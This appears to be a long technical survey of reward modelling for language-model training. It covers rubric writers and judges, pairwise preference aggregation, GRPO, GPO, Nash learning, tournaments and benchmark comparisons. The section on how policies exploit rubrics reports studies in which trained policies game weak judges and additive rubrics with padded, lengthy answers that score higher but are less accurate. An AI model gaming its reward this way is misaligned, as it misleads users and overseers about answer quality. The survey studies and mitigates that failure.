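| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Much of the gain from 67.9% to 71.0% only offsets the randomness of sampling. A single judgement scored 69.9%, as noted above, when the model always wrote its most probable next word. Summing 32 judgements scores only 1.1 points higher than that and takes about 32 times the compute. Filtering adds another 1.8 points.

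### Rubric-ARM: training the writer and the judge in turn

DeepSeek-GRM uses the same model to write criteria and apply them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which uses two models with 8 billion parameters each. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The other takes the prompt, the rubric and two answers, discusses each criterion and selects the better answer.

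Preference datasets contain winners but no rubrics, so nobody can tell the rubric writer directly whether it did well. Xu and colleagues first train both models to imitate rubrics and judgements written by other models. They then alternate between two kinds of reinforcement learning:

1. They freeze the rubric writer, store one rubric for each prompt, and train the judge. The judge earns a reward for naming the winner in the dataset, plus a smaller incentive to address every criterion in the required format.
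2. They freeze the judge and train the rubric writer. A rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to the right winner and 0 if it doesn't.

If the judge and the rubric writer learned at the same time, the judge would have to adapt to changing rubrics, and each rubric's reward would depend on a changing judge. Xu and colleagues train the judge first because the rubric writer's updates are noisier, which they prove under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients. The proof gives a reason to expect the judge to learn more steadily, but it doesn't establish that this order produces a better final system.

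The rubric writer never sees the answers, so it cannot just describe the winning one, as a model that extracts criteria from a labelled pair could. It can still learn patterns in the dataset. If longer answers usually win, the rubric writer will often earn the reward by including a criterion that favours plenty of detail, whether or not the detail helps the user.

Xu and colleagues report that Rubric-ARM achieves an average gain of 4.7% on reward model benchmarks. Its rubrics may not work as well with a different judge. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them for pointwise scoring, with GPT-4.1-mini checking each criterion. The rubrics averaged 68.5% on nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote without special training. Rubric-ARM trains its rubric writer to help one particular pairwise judge, so this test is weak evidence of how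 well that writer and judge work together.

### What rubrics leave out

Model-written rubrics often omit criteria that people consider important. *RubricBench* (2026) compared them with human rubrics and found that the best method, which started from general criteria chosen by people, recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. Several other methods produced long lists, but more than 70% of their items counted as hallucinated. For one infeasible request, the human rubric required the answer to acknowledge the infeasibility, while the model-written rubric checked whether the answer used particular software libraries.

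Model-written rubrics can be better than human-written ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts compared rubrics for long research answers. Rubrics that a model had assembled from the contents of many reports won 70% of their comparisons, ordinary model-written rubrics won 40%, and human-written rubrics won 28%. A model that has read many good reports may notice points that one person forgets. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents another method for improving rubrics automatically, still recommends that experts review and correct the results.

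A rubric can omit a necessary criterion or state one too vaguely. Yang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric covers only the capital. In the second, a rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

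One remedy is to look for gaps in the rubric before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Average accuracy on nine test sets rose from 70.1% to 77.1%. When the trial answers were written without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy reached 72.8%, so the deliberate search for loopholes accounts for more than half of the gain.

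### How policies exploit rubrics

During training, a policy can learn to exploit loopholes, including the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

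The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors, but both checkers made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of the errors, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the checker gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic without making the required point.

Better checking cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with the strong checker, three judge models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When the same models compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

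Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the criteria. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than to anticipate every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for accuracy and avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

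*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a critical one that the answer misses. In the burn example, an answer that never mentions water can score 6 out of 10, and so can an answer that gives only the most important advice, to hold the burn under running water. When the critical step is difficult, a policy can therefore raise its score more by adding easy extras.

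The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

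Changing only how the criteria combine recovered part of the loss:

| Reward | HealthBench score | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
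| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The overall score did as well as the more elaborate rewritten groups, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier preference for it. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the problem. Every trained policy in the table still scored far below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Regrouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of the loss, so much of the rest could come from important faults that the rubrics omit, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

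The damage also depends on the task. Under a weighted sum, scores on criteria held out from training fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medical rubrics often give credit for naming a relevant item, which is very easy for a policy to do, while science rubrics more often require a derivation. The study doesn't establish why writing improved, but suggests that the policy may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

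## How do many judgements become one training signal?

Training needs a number for each answer, but a pairwise judge produces only preferences between answers. Comparing every pair among $N$ answers takes $N(N-1)/2$ judgements, which is 28 for eight answers and 4,950 for 100, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Developers therefore need a rule for combining the judgements, and often a way to make fewer of them. GPMs avoid the extra computation because they process each answer only once, but they still need a rule for combining preferences.

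### One cycle, three results

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Three common rules give three different results:

| Answer | Average win rate | Majority wins | Share of the Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.35 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 2/3 |

A's average win rate is 65%, the mean of 90% against B and 40% against C. It is the highest of the three because A beats B so heavily.

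Counting majority wins, which voting theorists call Copeland's method, treats a 90% win and a 60% win alike, so the three answers tie. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method to pick the best of several machine translations in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They trace it to Ramon Llull, who wrote about elections in the thirteenth century.

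The Nash mixture, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, is the set of proportions that no rival can beat more than half the time. If a policy always gave A, a rival could always give C and win 60% of the time. If it always gave C, a rival could win 60% of the time with B. But B loses to A 90% of the time, so a small share of A in the mixture is enough to deter a rival from giving B, and C can take up most of the rest. Against the full mixture, A, B and C each win exactly 50% of the time.

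The result also depends on whether the judge always names the majority's choice. If it does, A's measured win rate is 100% against B and 0% against C, and all three answers average 50%, as they do when developers count majority wins. Judges trained on verdict rewards tend to name the majority's choice.

### Group-relative advantages

GRPO, the algorithm that J1 and RM-R1 use to train judges, can also train a policy on these combined numbers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of training after the initial stage. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, for which *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the usual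 formula:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a value model, which predicts the reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

If the rewards are the average win rates in the example, the advantages are +1.22 for A, 0 for C and −1.22 for B. Win rates of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would give the same advantages. In a balanced cycle, every answer has an average win rate of 0.50, so every advantage is zero.

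Averaging turns even a cyclic preference into one number per answer, but that number depends on the other answers in the group. The table shows the expected win rates for different mixes of A, B and C, counting a comparison between two copies of the same answer as 50%:

| Share of A, B and C in the group | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.495 | 0.365 | 0.535 | C |
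| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 | B |
| 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

A policy that starts with equal shares of A, B and C first learns to give A more often and B less often. Once B makes up less than a sixth of the answers, C scores above A and starts to gain on it. Once A makes up less than a sixth, B scores above C. Training can therefore cycle. The Nash mixture is the only one in which no answer has an advantage.

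A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot cause this circling. The group's average depends on its members, but subtracting it shifts every score equally, so A stays above C. Average win rates also keep a fixed order if the preferences meet the condition Okahara and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. The competitors then affect only the gaps between the answers' win rates.

A group average can also hide which quality led an answer to win its comparisons. Umer and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate advantage for each pair of numbers in a GPM's vectors.

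### General Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the GPM, designed General Preference Optimization (GPO) to train a policy on its scores. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes $K$ answers to a prompt. The GPM compares every pair, and each answer gets its average score against the group:

$$\hat s(y_i)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(y_i\succ y_k).$$

The next policy is trained to minimise the squared error

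$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\frac{\hat s(y)}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

In other words, the algorithm tries to multiply each answer's probability by $\exp(\hat s/\beta)$.

In the example, the GPM's scores (the log-odds) are 2.20 for A over B and 0.41 for each of the other two wins. The averages are therefore 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B. These averages add up to zero because every win for one answer is an equal loss for another.

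With $\beta=1$ and equal starting shares, the targets are 61% for A, 33% for C and 18% for B. These add up to 112%, so no policy can reach all three. The exact formula includes a term that corrects this, but Zhang and colleagues set it to zero, arguing that it becomes negligible late in training, when the answers score about equally against one another.

Most earlier methods maximise the probability of winning, while GPO maximises the average log-odds. A 99% win rate counts for only slightly more than a 90% win rate under the older rule, but its log-odds are about twice as large (4.6 against 2.2). Switching from win rates to log-odds also changes the equilibrium mixture, raising C from 67% to 73% and lowering A and B from 17% to 13.5% each.

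Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches such an equilibrium if the scores are bounded and the policy can fit each round's targets. The proof doesn't cover the last policy, which is normally the only one developers keep.

One experiment compared GPO with Self-Play Policy Optimization (SPPO), a similar method that uses win rates. Each method trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each of four reward models, and the score was how often GPT-4-turbo preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. GPO scored higher in every case after the first two rounds. After the third, it led by 2.1 and 2.6 points with the two smaller reward models but trailed by 2.4 and 0.1 points with the two larger ones. The results therefore don't support the claim that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO.

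### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues train towards the Nash mixture directly. Their objective is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$. The best policy is the one that does best against its most dangerous rival. Since any policy ties with itself, it can guarantee a win rate of at least 50%.

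In practice, they also penalise both policies for drifting from the starting model, which makes the equilibrium unique. The strength of this penalty, $\tau$, matters a great deal in the example. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, the equilibrium is:

| Penalty strength $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% |

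With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to equal shares and A ranks first, as it does by average win rate. C becomes the main answer only when the penalty is weak.

Munos and colleagues train the policy by sampling one answer from it and another from an opponent. The preference model gives the probability that the policy's answer wins. They subtract 1/2 and a penalty term from this probability, and use the result to make the policy's answer more or less likely. Each training answer needs only one comparison.

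If the opponent is the current policy, training can circle the equilibrium without settling. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent. They prove that when each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium, so there is no need to store and average old policies. A real language model cannot adjust each answer separately, so they tested an approximation on text summarisation. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged the results:

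| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against a policy trained on scalar rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

Training against the unchanging starting model gave by far the worst result, probably because the policy soon wins nearly every comparison and has little left to learn from. The mixture's lead is less certain. Mixtures with weights of 25% and 37.5% won 51.9% and 56.1% of comparisons against the scalar-trained policy, so the results do not change smoothly with the weight. Munos and colleagues also warn that the comparison with scalar rewards isn't fully fair, because the two methods used different models as judges.

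### ByteDance's fixed reference answer

Comparing each new answer with a single reference answer reduces the number of comparisons to $N$. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance did this. The judge takes the question and both answers as input, and outputs the probability that the new answer is better. It is run on the pair in both orders, and the reward is the average of the two probabilities. An answer identical to the reference therefore gets exactly 0.5.

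The judge was trained on about 262,000 human comparisons. It was more accurate than a scalar reward model on ByteDance's own test set (69.5% against 65.8%) and on unfamiliar prompts (74.4% against 70.9%), and about as accurate on RewardBench.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO. It scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO on scalar rewards. On eight public benchmarks, it gained an average of 1.1 points over ordinary PPO. The largest gain was on a reasoning test (50.2 to 54.2), while the coding score fell (47.4 to 45.9).

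These gains have at least two possible causes. The judge is more accurate, and its reward is a probability, which levels off once an answer is clearly better than the reference. A scalar model can also produce this kind of reward, using $\sigma(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{reference}})$. Training a policy on that reward would separate the two effects, but the main comparison uses ordinary scalar rewards.

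PPO's value model poses another difficulty, because the reward depends on a reference answer that the policy isn't given. Giving the value model the reference answer improved results in five of six skill areas, but its predictions then used information the policy didn't have.

The reference answers came from the starting model. For each prompt, Xu, Zuo and colleagues sampled several answers and used a scalar reward model to choose one. They tested different choices on a smaller policy:

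| Reference answer | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references generally helped, which is consistent with the poor result Munos and colleagues got from an opponent that was too easy to beat. Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the decline after 30 to errors in the scalar model's choices. They suggest that the worst of five answers beat a single random answer because its quality varies less from one prompt to the next. The differences are small, so these explanations are tentative.

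A fixed reference works badly when preferences form a cycle, because the choice of reference determines the winner. In the example, C gets the highest reward if the reference is A, A gets it if the reference is B, and B gets it if the reference is C.

### Tournaments

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's answers with one another, using tournament formats borrowed from sport. The team at Alibaba trained agents that use tools over many steps to plan trips or write research reports. When a judge scored each attempt alone, the scores bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores of one attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts. GRPO then amplifies this noise by dividing by the standard deviation.

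ArenaRL's judge reads two attempts together, in both orders, and the attempt with the higher total score wins. The team tested five formats with groups of eight:

- **Round robin.** Every attempt meets every other, and the win rate decides the ranking.
- **Anchor.** The policy writes one attempt by always choosing its most probable next token. The others are each compared with it and ranked by their scores.
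- **Seeded single elimination.** The anchor format produces a first ranking. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, and so on, and losers drop out. An attempt's final rank depends on how far it gets, with average scores breaking ties.
- **Double elimination.** The first pairings are random, and an attempt drops out after two losses.
- **Swiss system.** Nobody drops out. In each round, attempts with the same record meet.

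The win rates below come from two AI judges that compared each trained agent's travel plans with those of a strong commercial model. The comparison counts follow from the rules of each format.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Comparisons for 100 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 99 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | about 350 | 28.3% |
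| Double elimination | 14 | 198 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 198 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 4,950 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons. Without seeding, two strong attempts can meet early, which eliminates one of them too soon. However, the test had only 250 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points. Every format clearly beat the starting model, but the order of the best formats is uncertain.

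ArenaRL turns the ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best attempt to 0 for the worst, and then computes GRPO advantages. With eight attempts, the advantages always run from +1.53 to −1.53. This prevents scores from bunching, but it can still amplify noise. If all eight attempts are equally good, the tournament still ranks them and the policy gets a full-sized update. The method helps only if the judge compares attempts more reliably than it scores them.

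In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with single scores. On research reports the win rates were 64.3% and 25.2%, and ArenaRL's agent produced a valid report 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GRPO's. Part of this gap may not come from pairwise judging, because ArenaRL's judge read each agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while the GRPO baseline's judge read only the answer. On writing tasks, which don't depend on tools, the gap was smaller but still substantial, with ArenaRL scoring 80.3 and GRPO 73.6, from a starting score of 72.2.

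Wu and colleagues use a simpler way to reduce the number of comparisons when choosing among 16 translations, eight from each of two models. They run a full round robin within each set of eight, then compare each winner with the translations in the other set. This takes 142 judgements instead of 240, counting both orders. The method is riskier when each model's best translation is hard to identify, and their judge picked the translation that human experts rated highest only 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among eight.

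### Live opponents and a fitted Bradley–Terry model

On some tasks, an automatic check often gives every answer the same score. For example, GRPO gets no training signal from a mathematics problem if all eight attempts are right or all are wrong. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairwise judge only for these tied groups. The judge compares the written reasoning, so it can rank a sound proof above a lucky guess.

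The researchers, from Cambridge and Mistral, also avoid waiting for the slowest attempt. As soon as the policy finishes an attempt, the judge compares it with the best, worst and median attempts so far. The second attempt has one possible opponent, the third has two, and each later one has three. A group of eight therefore takes $1+2+3\times5=18$ comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and a group of 100 would take 294.

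Raw win rates would be misleading here because attempts face different opponents. Suppose the best and worst attempts have Bradley–Terry scores of 2 and −2. An attempt with a score of 1 beats the best one 27% of the time, while an attempt with a score of −1 beats the worst one 73% of the time. If these were their only opponents, the weaker attempt would have the higher win rate.

Zhou and colleagues correct for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results of each group. The model consists of one score per attempt, with no neural network, and a small penalty keeps the scores from becoming extreme when there are few comparisons. They then rescale the scores so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The pairwise judge therefore supplies the verdicts, and the Bradley–Terry model combines them. The correction is reliable only if the verdicts roughly follow Bradley–Terry. If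 they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs were compared.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Judge calls per group, on average | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check only | 0 | 46.3 |
| Judge scores single attempts, all groups | 8 | 47.3 |
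| Judge scores single attempts, tied groups only | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Judge compares all pairs, all groups | 28 | 51.6 |
| Judge compares all pairs, tied groups only | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Live opponents, tied groups only | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a judge for the tied groups. Scoring attempts one at a time gained 5.0 points over the automatic check, and live comparisons added another 2.6. Those 2.6 points may overstate the benefit of pairwise judging, because the single-attempt judge used a rubric with only three possible scores, which makes ties common.

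Using the tied groups also saved computation. With the automatic check alone, the training system discarded these groups and generated new attempts, for a total of 908 attempts per training step. With live opponents, it generated 455, and each step took 27% less time.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming agents whose solutions all pass the tests. The policy compares two of its own attempts using a rubric for good debugging and editing. Its judgements agreed moderately with a stronger outside model's (F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement fell somewhat late in training, which is a concern when a policy judges its own work.

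### What laboratories report using

Several laboratories describe pairwise judging in their technical reports, and all of them reduce the comparisons to one reward per answer.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended requests such as creative writing. It ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, to keep its standards tied to something objective. This may help the judge spot errors, but it is less clear why training on mathematics would improve its judgement of poetry.

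For each answer, Kimi K2's training minimises

$$\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. Apart from a constant factor, this is the GPO loss with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$, since GPO's average scores already have a mean of zero. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal rewards produces only a small update. The report's account of the judge doesn't explain how a ranking becomes the reward $r$.

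For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 judgements, so the judge compared each answer only with the next one in a circle, which took 16. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs to get a higher-quality signal.

In a circle, each answer is compared with only its two neighbours, so a mediocre answer between two bad ones would win both comparisons. NVIDIA's judge reduces this problem because it gives each answer a helpfulness score as well as ranking the pair. An answer's score can still change depending on which neighbour it is compared with, but it carries more information than a win or a loss. Both models' training also adjusts the rewards to favour shorter answers of similar quality.

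To train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, the online retailer Shopee compares each new answer with a reference answer where one is available (*Each Prompt Matters*, 2025). An 8-billion-parameter judge gives a reward of 1 if the new answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. This takes one comparison per answer, but it discards more information than ByteDance's version, which keeps the probability. If every answer in a group is at least as good as the reference, all the rewards are equal and a group-relative method gets no training signal from that prompt.

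## Which kind of model predicts preferences better?

When different kinds of reward model are trained from the same base model on the same data, their average scores are usually within a few points of one another. General preference models (GPMs) and the hybrid model, which adds a scalar reward to a GPM, score slightly higher than Bradley–Terry models on most tests. Generative judges do better on some kinds of question and worse on others. Changing the training data can affect a score more than changing the kind of model.

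### GPMs and hybrids against Bradley–Terry

Zhang and colleagues trained GPMs and Bradley–Terry models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset and tested them on RewardBench. They used two base models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the experiment with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, and added the hybrid model and a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2. These are the best scores for each kind of model:

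| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, original study | 2B | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| RewardBench, repeat study | 2B | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| RewardBench, original study | 8B | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| RewardBench, repeat study | 8B | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
| RewardBench 2, repeat study | 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, repeat study | 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

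The small GPM led the small Bradley–Terry model by 7.44 points in the original study but by only 1.23 in the repeat. With two numbers per answer, the GPM scored 80.33% in the original study and 80.99% in the repeat. Most of the difference comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which scored almost 5 points higher in the repeat.

Neither study explains this, but the training loss is a possible cause. Zhang and colleagues divided the GPM's scores by 0.1, a value they tuned for the GPM on a validation set, but the Bradley–Terry loss they print doesn't include this division. The repeat study divided every model's scores by 0.1. Dividing the scores doesn't change which preferences a Bradley–Terry model can represent, but it makes each training step move the predicted probabilities further, which may help when training lasts only two passes. The GPM's other special features are less likely to be responsible,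 because small GPMs that Zhang and colleagues trained without the prompt-dependent weights or the unit-length constraint still scored about 81%.

With the 8-billion-parameter base, the two studies agree much more closely, and the GPM leads by 1.34 points in one and 0.68 in the other. The lead may be smaller here because a model that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, but the GPM had no lead on RewardBench 2, where there was plenty of room. Perhaps a larger base model represents answers well enough that a single output number is sufficient, but two base models from different families are too few to tell.

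The headline figures are also higher because Zhang and colleagues tested four vector sizes and reported the lead for whichever scored highest on the benchmark. The best size was six numbers for the small model and eight for the large one. Averaging over all four sizes cuts the lead from 7.44 to 6.16 points for the small model and from 1.34 to 1.12 for the large one. Including versions without the weights or the constraint, they trained 16 GPMs from the larger base, with scores from 90.18% to 91.90%. The average of the 16 is only half a point above the Bradley–Terry model's score, and three of them scored below it.

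The hybrid's results vary in a similar way. On RewardBench 2, two of the larger hybrids that each lacked one component scored 71.04% and 71.25%, both higher than the best complete version.

None of these tables has error bars, and each score seems to come from a single training run. For the larger base model, the limited number of test questions alone creates a standard error of about 0.6 points in the average score on RewardBench and 1.2 points on RewardBench 2. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of that error, but variation between training seeds would add more.

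### What the averages hide

RewardBench gives its four categories equal weight, although they differ greatly in size. The Chat category has 358 of the 2,985 prompts but makes up a quarter of the score. Zhang and colleagues' best large GPM got 18 more Chat prompts right than the Bradley–Terry model, and those 18 prompts account for 1.26 points of its 1.34-point lead. The GPM was also slightly better on difficult chat prompts and slightly worse on safety and reasoning.

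On RewardBench 2, equal weighting works against the GPM. Converting the percentages for the larger base into numbers of correct answers gives:

| Domain | Questions | Bradley–Terry | GPM, two numbers | Hybrid, two numbers plus a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 307 | 316 | 325 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 118 | 114 | 110 |
| Safety | 450 | 417 | 415 | 418 |
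| Focus | 495 | 450 | 466 | 469 |
| Ties | 102 | 75 | 73 | 76 |
| **Total** | **1,865** | **1,422** | **1,438** | **1,454** |

The GPM gained 25 questions in Factuality and Focus and lost 9 in the other four domains, a net gain of 16. But the lost questions are mostly in small domains, where each question has more effect on the average, so the averages are almost identical.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* presents the hybrid's higher score on Ties as evidence that it handles several equally good answers better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,763 questions outside Ties, which leaves 102 in Ties, and the hybrid leads the Bradley–Terry model by one of those 102.

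Neither benchmark contains a preference cycle, so a scalar model could score 100% on either. Where GPMs and hybrids score higher, they learned ordinary rankings better, possibly because they have more parameters or fit the training data more closely. These results are not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

The hybrid seems likely to have a small advantage. It beat Bradley–Terry with both base models on both benchmarks, by 0.85 to 2.44 points. On RewardBench 2, 15 of the 16 hybrids, including those with a component removed, scored above the Bradley–Terry model. But these comparisons appear to rest on one Bradley–Terry training run per base model, and the gap between the two studies shows how much a baseline's score can vary. Repeating the baseline with several seeds, and tuning it as carefully as the GPM, would take little compute and settle whether the advantage is real.

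### Scalar, pairwise and generative models from one base

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek compared more varied designs. They trained five kinds of model from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, giving each as much of the same training data as its format allowed. One part of the PPE benchmark consists of human preferences, and another tests whether a judge picks the correct answer on checkable tasks such as mathematics. The RMB benchmark covers helpfulness and harmlessness in many everyday situations.

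| Model | Type | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | Generative, pairwise | 83.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Bradley–Terry | Scalar, pointwise | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| CLoud | Semi-scalar, pointwise | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| PairRM | Scalar, pairwise | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
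| DeepSeek-GRM | Generative, pointwise | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

The averages differ by only 2.1 points, but scores on a single benchmark differ by up to 11. The Bradley–Terry model came first on human preferences and on checkable tasks, where it beat DeepSeek-GRM by 6.9 points. It came last on RMB, 11.1 points behind the top model. DeepSeek-GRM has the highest average only because of RMB. Without that benchmark, its average would be 70.2%, compared with 72.2% for Bradley–Terry and 72.6% for PairRM.

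Liu and colleagues describe the scalar models as biased towards particular domains and their own model as more even across domains. This is fair if a developer needs one judge for every kind of request. Going by this table, though, a developer who mainly wants to predict which chat answer people will prefer would do better with the Bradley–Terry model.

The table offers little evidence that pairwise judging is itself an advantage. PairRM beat Bradley–Terry by 0.4 points on average, scoring 5.4 points higher on RewardBench but about 2 points lower on each part of PPE. Among the generative models, the one that scores each answer beat the one that picks a winner, although their training also differed. DeepSeek-GRM's lead depends on always choosing the most probable next word. When its judgements are sampled randomly, a single one averages 67.9%, below Bradley–Terry.

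Other matched comparisons are more favourable to judges that read both answers or write out their reasoning. The pairwise classifiers from Munos and colleagues and from ByteDance were more accurate than scalar models on most tests. Song and colleagues' generative judges were also more accurate than scalar models on difficult pairs. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same labels, and found that the generative one was much better at ranking answers, though it calls this result preliminary.

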